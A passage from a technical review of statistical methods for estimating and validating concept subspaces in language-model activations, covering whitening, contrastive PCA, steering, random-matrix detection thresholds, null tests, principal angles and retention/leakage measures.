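Truncation removes the low-variance directions entirely. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) includes a version that reduces the dimension of the activations with PCA and then measures Mahalanobis distance, which is Euclidean distance after whitening. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* keeps every direction whose variance is more than 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest. This threshold removes directions whose only variance is rounding error, but it would keep the noisy direction in the example, whose variance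 is 10⁻⁴ times that of the other direction.

All these choices matter more when the background is small. A covariance matrix estimated from n activations has at most n − 1 directions with any variance. For a model with d = 4,096, 600 prompts would leave at least 3,497 directions with an estimated variance of zero. Adding a ridge of 0.001 would raise the variance in each of them to 0.001. In a whitened cosine, a component along one of those directions would count about 1,000 times as much as an equal component along a direction with variance 1. The result could depend mainly on directions that the 600 prompts provide no information about.

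Having more activations than dimensions makes Σ invertible but doesn't make it accurate. If the true variance were 1 in every direction and the background had 2d independent activations, the estimated variances would run from about 0.09 to 2.9. With 10d activations, which is about 41,000 for LLaMA-2, they would still run from 0.47 to 1.7. Activations from many positions in one text add less information than the same number from separate texts, because neighbouring activations resemble each other.

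### Where concepts lie among the vocabulary's directions

Truncation is safe only if the concept doesn't lie in the low-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues examined which directions concepts lie in, but they measured variance over the vocabulary vectors rather than activations.

They first asked whether whitening helps carry concepts from one language to another. The standard approach finds the rotation that best matches one set of vectors to another. They added whitening with the unembedding matrix and compared the result with the plain rotation across 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they built false covariance matrices that kept the real eigenvalues but had random eigenvectors.

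The real matrix beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the false one in 51.0%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.95). Both figures are close to 50%, which may simply mean that neither matrix helped. Acharya and colleagues instead conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions, regardless of what those directions mean. That is doubtful, because the false matrix's random eigenvectors don't line up with the high-variance directions, so it can't have damped them selectively. These results are evidence against one use of the causal inner product, in which whitening had no nuisance to move down a ranking.

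The experimenters then ordered the eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix from highest variance to lowest. For each of 27 concepts, they computed a mean difference from the final-layer activations of Park and colleagues' word pairs, and measured how much of its squared length lay along each eigenvector. Their score is negative when this squared length accumulates more slowly than the variance does, which means that the concept lies towards the low-variance end.

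The average score was −0.282, and it was negative in all 17 models. Much of this would be expected even for random directions, which scored between −0.16 and −0.28. If the top tenth of directions holds 30% of the variance, for example, a random direction still has only about a tenth of its squared length there, so its score is negative. A fairer test compares the concepts with random directions in the same model. The concepts lay further towards the low-variance end in 13 of the 17 models, and by 0.082 on average across all 17. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

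Subtraction could have caused the pattern by cancelling high-variance components that the two words share. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues found directions in two ways that involve no subtraction:

| Source of the directions | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Gemma-2 2B | −0.230 to −0.240 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Gemma-2 9B | −0.276 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.193 |
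| Linear classifier | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.167 |
| Linear classifier | Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.185 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once.) These scores all fall within the range for random directions. In Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, the classifiers scored −0.185 and random directions scored −0.175. The checks therefore do little to rule out an effect of subtraction, although the experimenters treat the scores as confirmation because they are all well below zero.

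Other variations support the main result more convincingly. It held for 15 further categories of word pairs, such as countries and their languages, and for eight ways of computing the covariance. The average score also became more negative with depth, from −0.009 for the input embeddings to −0.171 after the first layer and −0.295 halfway through the model.

Differences between the vocabulary vectors showed the opposite pattern. In four models, the concept pairs lay towards the high-variance end, with scores between 0.046 and 0.103, while random pairs of tokens scored about −0.10. This reversal would be expected from Park and colleagues' formula for an edit, at least in the final layer, because multiplying a vocabulary difference by Cov(γ)⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector of Cov(γ) by the variance in that direction. If a difference has equal components along directions with variances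 of 100 and 1, the corresponding activation direction has a component 100 times larger along the low-variance direction.

Acharya and colleagues also tested whether the two ends affect a model differently. They split each concept direction into its components along the top tenth and the bottom tenth of the eigenvectors and added each part to the activations at four layers. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, on ten Wikipedia passages. They tested five models at six strengths, for a total of 30 settings. The edit severely damaged the model in many of these, so they counted only the 13 settings in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

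Seven of the 13 settings showed a significant difference, and in all seven the high-variance part did more damage. At one strength in Gemma-2 2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8%, while the low-variance part raised it by 1.8%. The seven settings came from four models, and Mistral-7B's only usable setting was inconclusive. The experimenters acknowledge that they chose the 1,000% limit after seeing the results, and the only significant result in the opposite direction lies outside that limit. They also didn't test whether the low-variance part still changes the concept effectively, so it might do less damage simply because it is less effective.

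The main limitation of these results for whitening with a background of texts is that they use the covariance of vocabulary vectors. Activations may vary a great deal in a direction where vocabulary vectors hardly vary. Acharya and colleagues leave the covariance of activations for future work, and their concepts are properties of single words. Their results are a reason to check what truncation discards, but they don't show that concepts such as politeness lie in the low-variance directions of Σ.

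### Eigenvalues as a check on the pairs

Whitened PCA returns a best direction and a full list of eigenvalues. Schouten and Bloem use such a list to check whether a dataset isolates a single feature.

Their background is the pairs themselves, after subtracting the mean separately from each side. For any score, let s₁ and s₀ be its values for the two members of a pair. Then

(s₁ − s₀)² + (s₁ + s₀)² = 2s₁² + 2s₀²

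Averaging over pairs and dividing by the mean square of the score over all the texts gives

r + c = 4

where r is the ratio for the differences and c is the same ratio for the sums. If the two members always have opposite scores, r is 4. If their scores are uncorrelated r is 2, and if they are equal it is 0. Looking for the direction in which the members differ most is therefore the same as looking for the one in which their sum is smallest. This is why their two eigenvalue problems, described earlier, gave the same vectors in reverse order.

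If the pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. It was for the Amazon reviews, but for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the eigenvalues fell gradually. Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method described earlier, gave less consistent results from run to run on the datasets where no single eigenvalue was much larger than the others.

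Two eigenvalues stood out on COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects. The first eigenvector predicted the right answer with only 53% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that it tracked sentiment. After a prompt about a host serving dinner, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 runs of contrast-consistent search, which reached 68%. The model represented plausibility, but the answers differed more in how pleasant they were.

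They also used the method to look for several features at once. They wrote four versions of each statement about which country a city is in, affirming or denying either the correct country or an incorrect one. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether they named the correct country, and the third by whether they contained a "not".

A single prominent eigenvalue suggests that the pairs vary mainly in one way, but that way could be sentiment or length. If every toxic comment is longer than its harmless counterpart by the same amount, toxicity and length vary together and produce one large eigenvalue. Reading the texts with extreme scores, as Schouten and Bloem did, identifies the feature.

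The ratio version also needs enough pairs. With 200 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, there are usually 199 independent directions along which the members of every pair have exactly opposite scores. All of them reach the maximum of 4, so the researcher can't learn anything about the concept from the list without first adding a ridge or reducing the dimensions. Schouten and Bloem based their eigenvalue plots on another version, which subtracts the ordinary variation and doesn't have this problem.

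### Subtracting instead of dividing

Contrastive PCA finds directions that vary a lot in one dataset and little in another by subtracting one covariance matrix from the other. Applied to the pairs, it would take the top eigenvectors of

M − wΣ

where M is the average of δδᵀ and the weight w sets how heavily ordinary variation counts. Setting w to zero gives plain uncentred PCA.

The table compares the methods on the length example, the error in a quiet direction, and a real shift in the quiet direction. Each cell gives the values for the two directions in the order named, and the method ranks the direction with the larger value first.

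| Shifts within pairs (ordinary standard deviation) | Plain PCA | Dividing | Subtracting, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 3 (5), politeness 1 (1) | 9, 1 | 0.36, 1 | −16, 0 |
| Error 0.1 (0.01), politeness 5 (1) | 0.01, 25 | 100, 25 | 0.01, 24 |
| Politeness 0.1 (0.01), wording 2 (1) | 0.01, 4 | 100, 4 | 0.01, 3 |

Both methods correct for length. Subtracting ignores the error in the quiet direction, but it also misses politeness when politeness is the quiet shift. The quiet shift is the same size in the last two cases, so no formula based on its size and variance can distinguish a concept from an error.

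A larger weight brings subtraction closer to division. If λ is the largest ratio of any direction, then uᵀMu − λuᵀΣu is never positive, and it is zero for the direction with that ratio. Subtracting with w = λ therefore gives the same top direction as whitening. In the last two cases λ is 100, so a weight of 100 would put the quiet direction first in both. A researcher can use either the weight or the ridge to move between plain and fully whitened PCA.

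Subtraction doesn't invert Σ, so a direction with an estimated variance of zero causes no trouble. But the result depends on the scale of each coordinate, as it does with plain PCA. Subtraction also returns eigenvectors that are perpendicular in the original space, and it uses the same vector for reading and writing. That vector can't be right for both uses when the concept is correlated with something else in ordinary text, as politeness was with business.

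In Schouten and Bloem's tests, whether they subtracted or divided made little difference to accuracy. At the final full stop, the two versions scored within two points of each other on all nine datasets. At the answer token, they did so on all but SNLI, where subtracting scored 82% and dividing scored 73%.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Xenos and colleagues ran the most extensive test of subtraction. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, filters a mean difference before using it to steer. It uses groups of texts, one per concept, instead of counterfactual pairs.

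The method first averages the means of all the groups to get a grand mean. For each concept c, let g_c be the group's mean minus the grand mean, and Σ_c the covariance within the group. The scatter of the group around the grand mean is

S_c = Σ_c + g_c g_cᵀ

This has the same form as M, with one term for the shared shift and another for the spread around it. For a target concept t, the method takes the top k eigenvectors of

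S_t − w · (average of S_c over the other concepts)

as the columns of V, and steers with VVᵀg_t. The filter removes parts of the target's shift that lie along directions in which the other concepts vary more.

In the planted-topic test described earlier, the steering score fell by 46% without the filter. With it, the score stayed at 88% of its value for balanced topics, even though the method had no topic labels.

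Xenos and colleagues also compared the method with six other ways of steering on three models and four benchmarks, and it scored highest in all 12 combinations. On concepts from *AxBench*, it led the next best steering method by 0.28 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 2, although prompting the model scored higher. In a blind comparison of 296 answers, 23 human raters gave it the highest average score, 1.01, and it scored higher than each alternative on 58 to 67% of the instructions the two had in common.

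Part of the improvement came from using the grand mean, so the experimenters tested the filter separately. The filter raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 for an ordinary mean difference and by 0.17 to 0.19 for a difference from the grand mean. In another test, 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit. The score was 0.811 with 10 concepts and 0.814 with 20, and it fell with 50.

Xenos and colleagues chose the weight w separately for each concept by cross-validation, and on *AxBench* the chosen values ranged from 0 to 300. For emotions, it was 0 in 5 of 21 combinations of model and emotion. With w = 0, the filter doesn't use the other concepts' scatter and keeps the directions in which the target's activations lie furthest from the grand mean. Tuning doesn't explain the whole result, because one fixed setting (k = 32 and w = 1) beat all six rival methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

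These experiments are good evidence that comparing a concept's variation with other variation can clean up a steering vector. They are only indirect evidence for whitening, because Xenos and colleagues tested neither a whitened version nor Fisher's discriminant. Dividing by the background variation, as both of those methods do, might have done better or worse, especially in directions where the background varies little.

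### A direct test of whitening

Sood doesn't compare his recipe with and without whitening. Schouten and Bloem make the closest comparison, but they test only one layer of one model and take the background from the pairs.

A direct test would keep the counterfactual pairs fixed and change only the matrix. A researcher could estimate three subspaces, using plain PCA, whitening with a covariance from separate background texts, and subtraction of that same covariance. She would tune the ridge and the subtraction weight on some pairs and compare the subspaces on others, including pairs in which the likely nuisances change in the opposite direction.

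Acharya and colleagues' false matrices would make a useful fourth condition. With thousands of dimensions and a reasonable ridge, a matrix with random eigenvectors rescales most difference vectors by roughly the same factor, so its results should resemble those of plain PCA. If whitening with the real covariance did clearly better than both, the improvement would have to come from the particular directions in which ordinary activations vary.

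## How many directions to keep

The researcher has to choose k, the number of directions in the subspace. A subspace with too few directions misses part of the concept, while one with too many includes nuisances and noise. Sood suggests choosing k by looking at the eigenvalues, cross-validating on a later task or relying on prior beliefs about how complex the concept is, and he expects k to be between 1 and 10.

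### The explained-variance curve

Researchers usually choose k by plotting the share of the total squared length that the top k directions explain. They look for a bend in the curve, or stop where it passes some level such as 90%.

This curve is misleading when there are few pairs and many dimensions. The m difference vectors span at most m dimensions, so m directions explain 100% of the total whatever the vectors contain. The top k directions explain at least k/m of the total because their eigenvalues are the largest of the m. With 20 pairs, the top ten directions always explain at least half, and they would explain about 53% if the differences were pure noise in 4,096 dimensions.

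Sood measures low rank by the share explained by the top k directions and by the reconstruction error, which is the fraction of a difference vector's length that lies outside the subspace. Both measures are weak because he computes them on the pairs that produced the subspace. With 20 pairs and k = 20, the reconstruction error is zero even for pure noise.

### What noise alone produces

Random matrix theory predicts the eigenvalues that noise would give. Suppose each whitened difference is a shared shift plus independent noise with variance 1 along each of the d axes. Write θ for the squared length of the shift and γ for d/m. Without any shift, the nonzero eigenvalues of M, the average of δδᵀ over the whitened differences, lie roughly between

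(√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)²

With d = 4,096 and m = 50, the nonzero eigenvalues of M run from about 65 to 101, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. Each noise vector has a squared length of about 4,096, which is spread over only 50 directions in M, so the average is about 82 per direction.

These eigenvalues are the ratios r from the calculation above. Unrelated texts would give a ratio of about 2 along a direction chosen in advance, or when measured on new pairs. On the 50 pairs used to find the direction, they would give a top ratio of about 202.

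A shared shift raises the top eigenvalue above the noise only if

θ > √γ

which is about 9 for 50 pairs. Above this threshold, the top eigenvalue is close to (1 + θ)(θ + γ)/θ, and the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is close to

(θ² − γ) / (θ(θ + γ))

Below the threshold, the squared cosine tends to zero, so the first component gives no information about the shift. The table gives the values for d = 4,096 and θ = 30, which corresponds to a shift of about 5.5 noise standard deviations.

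| Pairs | Top eigenvalue, noise only | Smallest detectable θ | Top eigenvalue, θ = 30 | Squared cosine, θ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 101 | 9.1 | 116 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 31 | 4.5 | 52 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 2.0 | 35 | 0.88 |

With 50 pairs, the estimated direction is about 60 degrees from the true one. The shift would hardly change the explained-variance curve, because the first component explains 2.8% of the total variance with the shift and 2.5% without it.

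Statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model, which Johnstone introduced. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found the threshold for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. According to *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017), Paul later showed that below the threshold, the leading estimated direction becomes perpendicular to the true one as the data grow. The formulas here follow from *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011), which treats a rectangular noise matrix with a fixed low-rank matrix added to it. A shift shared by all pairs adds such a matrix. The paper scales the noise differently, so its squared signal strength equals θm/d, and its condition that the square of this quantity exceed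 m/d becomes θ² > d/m.

The theorems hold in the limit of large matrices, and real noise is neither independent nor equally strong along every axis. If the noise variance is s instead of 1, the noise eigenvalues and the threshold are both multiplied by s. Better matching reduces this variance, and halving it lowers the threshold as much as collecting four times as many pairs.

If every pair moves the concept the same way, the mean difference has no such threshold. Its squared cosine with the true direction is about θ/(θ + γ), which for θ = 30 is 0.27 with 50 pairs and 0.88 with 1,000. With 50 pairs, a shift with θ = 9 is just too weak for PCA to detect, but the mean difference still has a squared cosine of about 0.10. PCA does worse because it ignores which member of each pair has more of the concept.

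### A null without the concept

Real noise departs from the theory, so it is safer to estimate the noise eigenvalues from data. To do this, the researcher alters the data to destroy the concept contrast, repeats the SVD, and keeps only the original components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the altered data. However, many obvious ways of shuffling the data don't destroy the contrast.

| Alteration | Effect on the concept contrast | When it is useful |
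|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two texts within pairs | None for uncentred PCA, since DᵀD stays the same | Testing the length of the mean difference |
| Permuting each column of D separately | Keeps the column means, and so the shared shift | Testing the spread after subtracting the mean |
| Flipping the sign of each entry of D separately | Scrambles a shift that is spread over many coordinates | Testing uncentred PCA |
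| Shuffling labels within families of three or more texts | Breaks the link between value and activation | Concepts with several values |
| Shuffling labels across all texts | Destroys the contrast, but also the matching | Unmatched texts |
| Writing new pairs that hold the concept fixed | Leaves only nuisances and noise | Any method, at the cost of more writing |

The classical version of this test, parallel analysis, permutes columns. With uncentred differences, θ = 30 and 50 pairs, it would give a null eigenvalue of about 116, the same as the real one, so the researcher would wrongly discard the concept.

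*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) proposes flipping signs instead. For whitened differences, the test would work as follows.

1. Compute the singular values of the m by d matrix of whitened differences.
2. Multiply every entry by +1 or −1 at random and record the largest singular value. Do this 99 times.
3. Keep the leading components of the real matrix, stopping at the first that doesn't exceed all 99 recorded values.

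If the matrix contains only noise, with independent entries symmetric around zero, this procedure keeps a component at most 1% of the time. Hong and colleagues also compare each singular value with the one in the same position in the flipped matrices, for example the third with the third. That version can keep more components, and they recommend the stricter first version when keeping too many would be harmful.

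Their main reason for preferring sign flips to permutation is uneven noise. Suppose a careful editor wrote half the pairs and a careless one wrote the other half. Permuting a column mixes the small entries with the large ones, which evens out the noise and makes the null eigenvalues too small. Flipping signs doesn't change the size of any entry. In one of their simulations with uneven noise and a single true component, permutation selected eleven components and sign flipping selected one.

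The sign-flip test can miss a shift that lies entirely in one coordinate, because flipping signs doesn't change that column's length and the null eigenvalue is then about as large as the real one. The test therefore depends on the coordinates, so different square roots of Σ⁻¹ can give different answers even though they give the same concept subspace. A bigger problem is that the test also counts nuisances as real components. A change of topic moves many coordinates together, as a change in politeness does, and flipping signs breaks up both patterns.

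Shuffling labels works well for concepts with several values. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied how three models represent quantities in two-digit arithmetic, such as the units digit of the answer. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity and applied SVD to the averages. They then shuffled the values across the problems 1,000 times and kept only the directions whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile of the corresponding values from the shuffled data. This test can reject every direction, but at least one survived in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept.

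With matched pairs, the same shuffle would bring back the topic variation that the pairs cancel, and a real concept could fail to stand out. Shuffling within families avoids this, but with only two texts per family, the shuffle can only swap them.

Baseline pairs that hold the concept fixed are the only null in the table that retains irrelevant differences in wording. The number of baseline pairs should match the number of real pairs, because the top eigenvalue from pure noise is 101 with 50 pairs but only 15 with 500. Noise alone would therefore give a small set of real pairs a larger top eigenvalue than a large set of baseline pairs.

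### Reconstructing held-out pairs

Held-out pairs are a fairer test of each direction because noise that happens to line up in one set of pairs won't line up in another. The researcher sets aside a fifth of the pairs and estimates V from the rest. For each column v of V, she averages the squared score (vᵀw)² over the held-out whitened differences w. She repeats this with each fifth in turn and compares the result with the average for random directions, which is 1 under the unit-noise assumption.

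Scoring directions on new pairs makes it easy to distinguish a real shift from noise, which is hard to do using the pairs the directions were estimated from. For a shift with θ = 30, the top direction from 50 pairs scores 116 on those pairs and about 8.3 on new ones (30 × 0.24, plus 1 for noise). A direction estimated from pure noise scores 101 on its own pairs and 1 on new ones.

Adding a direction never lowers the total share of held-out length that the subspace captures, so that share alone can't determine k. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that the share for translation differences in one layer rose from 47.9% with 10 directions to 74.0% with 100, compared with 2.8% for 100 random directions. A researcher has to decide whether each further direction adds enough to justify keeping it.

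A low share doesn't mean that the direction is wrong, either. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had a language model write positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences. They averaged the differences over 155 of the events to get a sentiment direction, without whitening. The direction was highly reproducible. In three models, its median cosine with average differences from 33 other events was 0.95 to 0.98. But it captured only 17 to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, a reconstruction error of 0.83 to 0.91 in Sood's terms. The two texts in each pair also differed in many ways besides sentiment.

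After removing the sentiment direction, Du and colleagues found that some of what remained was also reproducible. They averaged the remainders for each of the four tones, which gives at most three directions, and did the same for the audiences. Subspaces from the two separate sets of events agreed more than they did when the tone or audience labels were shuffled within each event. The change in activation from negative to positive evidently depends on the tone. Whether the extra directions belong in a sentiment subspace depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

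### Principal angles

Principal angles measure how far apart two estimated subspaces are, regardless of the basis used for each. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle when each subspace is limited to directions perpendicular to its member of the first pair, and so on up to k angles. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

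Take two planes in three dimensions. The first contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the second contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

UᵀV = [[1, 0], [0, 0.6]]

so the angles are 0 and about 53 degrees. The planes share a line and tilt away from each other around it.

*Keep It CALM* (2026) summarises the angles by their average squared cosine, which here is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The expected value for random subspaces is k/d, or 0.67 in this example, so the two planes overlap about as much as random ones would. In 4,096 dimensions, random planes would have an expected overlap of about 0.0005.

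Angles between subspaces should also be compared with a random baseline. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ten directions that predict whether a model's answer is likely to be right with ten that predict the confidence it expresses. The average angle was between 76.0 and 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer. Random subspaces of the same size averaged 79.1 degrees, so these angles are little evidence of overlap.

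With whitening, the simplest choice is to compare the matrices V, whose columns are already perpendicular. Both estimates should use the same Σ, or differences between the whitening matrices will affect the angles.

### Split halves and templates

Sood tests stability by randomly dividing the pairs into two halves, estimating a subspace from each, computing the principal angles between them, and repeating this over many splits. Large or highly variable angles mean that the subspace depends on which pairs the researcher happened to write.

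The angles between the halves overstate the error in the final estimate, because each half has only half the pairs and both estimates contain noise. For one direction, the cosine between the halves is roughly the squared cosine of either half with the truth. With 1,000 pairs and θ = 30, the halves are about 39 degrees apart, while the estimate from all 1,000 pairs is only about 21 degrees from the true direction. With 50 pairs, the halves are about 83 degrees apart, but their cosine of 0.13 is still eight times the typical cosine of about 0.016 between random directions, so there is probably a real shift that 50 pairs can't locate precisely.

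The two sets must not share pairs. To test how many pairs a mean difference needs, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares the mean of 15 to 150 pairs with the mean of 500. It finds that the cosine generally rises with the number of pairs, at a rate that varies between datasets. But the smaller sets come from the same 500 pairs, so even with pure noise, the mean of 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the mean of all 500.

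Noise also makes subspaces from separate templates disagree, since each template may have only 20 pairs. To measure how much disagreement noise causes, the researcher can draw random groups of 20 pairs from all the templates and compare the groups' subspaces. If subspaces from different templates are further apart than subspaces from these mixed groups, the subspace depends on the template.

However, agreement across contexts doesn't show that a subspace represents the intended concept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated four-dimensional subspaces for persona, style and topic in medicine, finance, sports and code. Between domains, the average squared cosine was 0.48 to 0.54 for persona, against a chance level of 0.0008. It was 0.77 to 0.83 for style, and even for topic it was 0.41 to 0.49. Persona pairs that accidentally differed in style could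 therefore have produced better agreement than pairs that differed only in persona.

### When only the span is determined

It is tempting to read the components one by one and call the first "deference" and the second "warmth". This is safe only if their eigenvalues are well separated. Suppose the true matrix has eigenvalues of 10 and 9.8 along the deference and warmth axes, and sampling error adds 0.1 to the two off-diagonal entries:

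[[10, 0.1], [0.1, 9.8]]

The eigenvectors of this matrix are 22.5 degrees from the two axes. If the second eigenvalue were 5, the same error would turn the eigenvectors by only about 1 degree. When two signals are equally strong, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem gives the angle between an estimated direction and the span of the two true ones, but not which direction in that span it is closest to.

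The plane can be stable across runs while its axes rotate within it. A text with concept coordinates (3, 1) on one run might have (2.8, −1.4) on another. Its distance from the origin and its projection onto the subspace would be the same, and so would the result of erasing the subspace. Naming the axes requires some pairs that change deference while holding warmth fixed, and others that change warmth while holding deference fixed.

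If the second and third eigenvalues are nearly equal, stopping at k = 2 keeps an arbitrary mixture of their eigenvectors, and the subspace will change from one sample to the next. It is better to keep both directions (k = 3) or neither (k = 1).

### A full-rank matrix with a low-rank effect

The number of nonzero singular values is a poor guide to how many directions matter, as Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) show in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They looked for the parts of LLaMA-2 7B's activations that carry a word's meaning and the parts that carry its spelling. They started from attention heads, the separate units within an attention component, rather than from counterfactual pairs and PCA on differences. Earlier work had found that some of these heads copy meanings and others copy exact tokens. Each head has a matrix that determines what it reads from an activation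 and adds to the residual stream. The researchers summed the matrices of 80 meaning heads to get one transformation, and those of 80 token heads to get another.

The transformations were tested on analogies, such as whether Athens − Greece + China comes closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 47% with raw activations and up to 80% after transforming them with the meaning heads. The token heads did better on tasks about the form of a word, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

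A single head's matrix has low rank, but the sum of 80 such matrices had full rank, so neither transformation strictly projected activations onto a subspace. Feucht and colleagues then set all but the largest singular values to zero. Accuracy held up when they kept as few as 256 of the 4,096 directions.

The 256-dimensional subspace has to represent capitals, family relations and many other kinds of meaning at once, so 256 isn't the dimension of a single concept. A task that needed finer distinctions might require more directions. The same procedure can be used with counterfactual pairs, removing the weakest directions until performance on a stated task drops, which gives a k for that task.

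### Sood's diagnostics and the option to reject

Sood groups his checks under four headings. He gives no baselines for them, but the tests above supply some.

| Diagnostic | What Sood computes | A suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Share explained by the top k directions, and reconstruction error | Held-out pairs, and a null without the concept |
| Stability | Principal angles between halves and between contexts | Random subspaces, and mixed groups of the same size |
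| Alignment | Whether scores change in the right direction, match ratings of the concept and show which text has more of it | The same measures on held-out pairs |
| Entanglement | Correlation of scores with changes in length, sentiment, perplexity or topic, and overlap with other concepts' subspaces | Pairs in which the nuisance changes the other way |

The overlap with other concepts can be large even when the data are sound. Kumar and colleagues found that 78 to 91% of their pairs of arithmetic concepts had subspaces closer together than expected by chance. Many of these concepts determine one another. In 23 × 17, for example, the product of the units digits, 21, determines both the final digit of the answer and the amount to carry.

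The four results lead to one of three verdicts. A subspace is clean if it has low rank, high stability, strong alignment and little entanglement. If the results are moderate, it is noisy, and Sood would treat any later estimates as exploratory. If the subspace does poorly on low rank or stability, or very poorly on alignment, he concludes that the data don't support a usable subspace for this concept in this model, and that later work shouldn't claim to isolate the concept. He sets no numerical cut-offs, so two researchers could reach different verdicts from the same results.

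A constant nuisance can pass all four checks. In the earlier example where every toxic rewrite was longer by the same amount, one direction explains everything, both halves give the same direction, and its score rises in every pair. The correlation check can't detect the change in length because it is constant, so the subspace would count as clean under Sood's rules.

The opposite error is to reject a concept because there are too few pairs. With 50 pairs and unit noise, PCA can't find a shift with θ = 5, and the directions estimated from the two halves would differ almost completely. The detection threshold drops below 5 at about 164 pairs. Before concluding that a model has no subspace for a concept, a researcher should repeat the stability test with increasing numbers of pairs and check whether the angles are still shrinking.

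## Testing whether the subspace contains the concept

A subspace can be reproducible and still hold only part of a concept. Du and colleagues' sentiment direction, for example, was nearly the same for different sets of events, but most of each individual difference lay outside it. A researcher with a politeness subspace therefore needs to check whether politeness can still be read from the part of the activation outside the subspace, and whether other things can be read from the part inside it. She can do this by training separate classifiers on the two parts.

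### Four measures on three sets of texts

Naowarat and colleagues do this with four measures. They start from texts labelled for two concepts, such as politeness and topic, and divide them into three sets with no texts in common. To test a politeness subspace:

1. Estimate the subspace from the first set.
2. Split each activation in the other two sets into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it.
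3. Using the second set, train linear classifiers to predict politeness and topic from each part, which makes four classifiers.
4. Score all four on the third set.

| Measure | What it records | Best possible value | Worst possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for politeness, from inside | Accuracy from the full activation | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest value |
| Leakage | Accuracy for politeness, from outside | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest value | Accuracy from the full activation |
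| Purity | Error rate for topic, from inside | Error rate of always guessing the commonest topic | Error rate from the full activation |
| Interference | Error rate for topic, from outside | Error rate from the full activation | Error rate of always guessing the commonest topic |

The first set has to be separate because LEACE's guarantee covers only the texts used to fit it. Both members of a counterfactual pair belong in the same set, and preferably all pairs from one template do too.

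High retention with low leakage means the subspace contains the concept, as far as linear classifiers can detect. If both are high, the concept is readable both inside and outside the subspace, so other subspaces might have worked equally well. Low retention with high leakage means the estimate missed the concept.

If both are low, the full activation may hardly encode the concept, or a classifier may need the two parts together. A classifier needs both parts for the four activations in *LEACE*'s appendix, described earlier. An orthogonal split along the mean difference puts the second number inside the subspace and the first outside. The second number alone gives 75% accuracy and the first alone gives 50%, but together they give 100%. The concept coordinate also gives 100%, so retention should be measured from the concept coordinates z, not from an orthogonal projection.

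Low purity matters less when interference is also low. Topic is then readable from the politeness subspace, but erasing the subspace does little harm because topic is also readable outside it.

### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to BERT's activations for short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. They compared five ways of estimating a subspace from labels:

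- the weights of a logistic regression classifier
- linear discriminant analysis
- the class means
- the covariance between activations and labels
- LEACE

They left out PCA because it doesn't use labels, so none of the five is the pair method. The table gives percentages.

| Subspace | Gender: retention, leakage | Profession: retention, leakage | Profession subspace, tested on gender: purity, interference |
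|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 60.3, 99.1 | 53.4, 74.3 | 4.6, 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3, 98.7 | 77.7, 63.8 | 13.5, 0.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3, 99.0 | 76.0, 63.0 | 26.6, 0.8 |
| Class means | 99.2, 58.2 | 72.2, 29.8 | 0.8, 14.8 |
| Covariance | 99.1, 58.6 | 72.0, 30.0 | 0.8, 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3, 58.6 | 76.0, 30.0 | 26.6, 15.1 |
| Best possible | 99.1, 53.5 | 74.7, 30.0 | 46.5, 0.9 |

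Logistic regression and LEACE both retained gender fully, but leakage was 98.7% for logistic regression and 58.6% for LEACE. Naowarat and colleagues warn that earlier studies of the geometry of concepts often chose subspaces by retention alone, so their conclusions may not hold for other subspaces that retain the concept equally well.

High retention means little without a random baseline of the same size, because random directions can also retain the concept. After BERT had been fine-tuned to predict professions, profession could be predicted from 28 random directions with 84.1% accuracy, the same as from the full activation.

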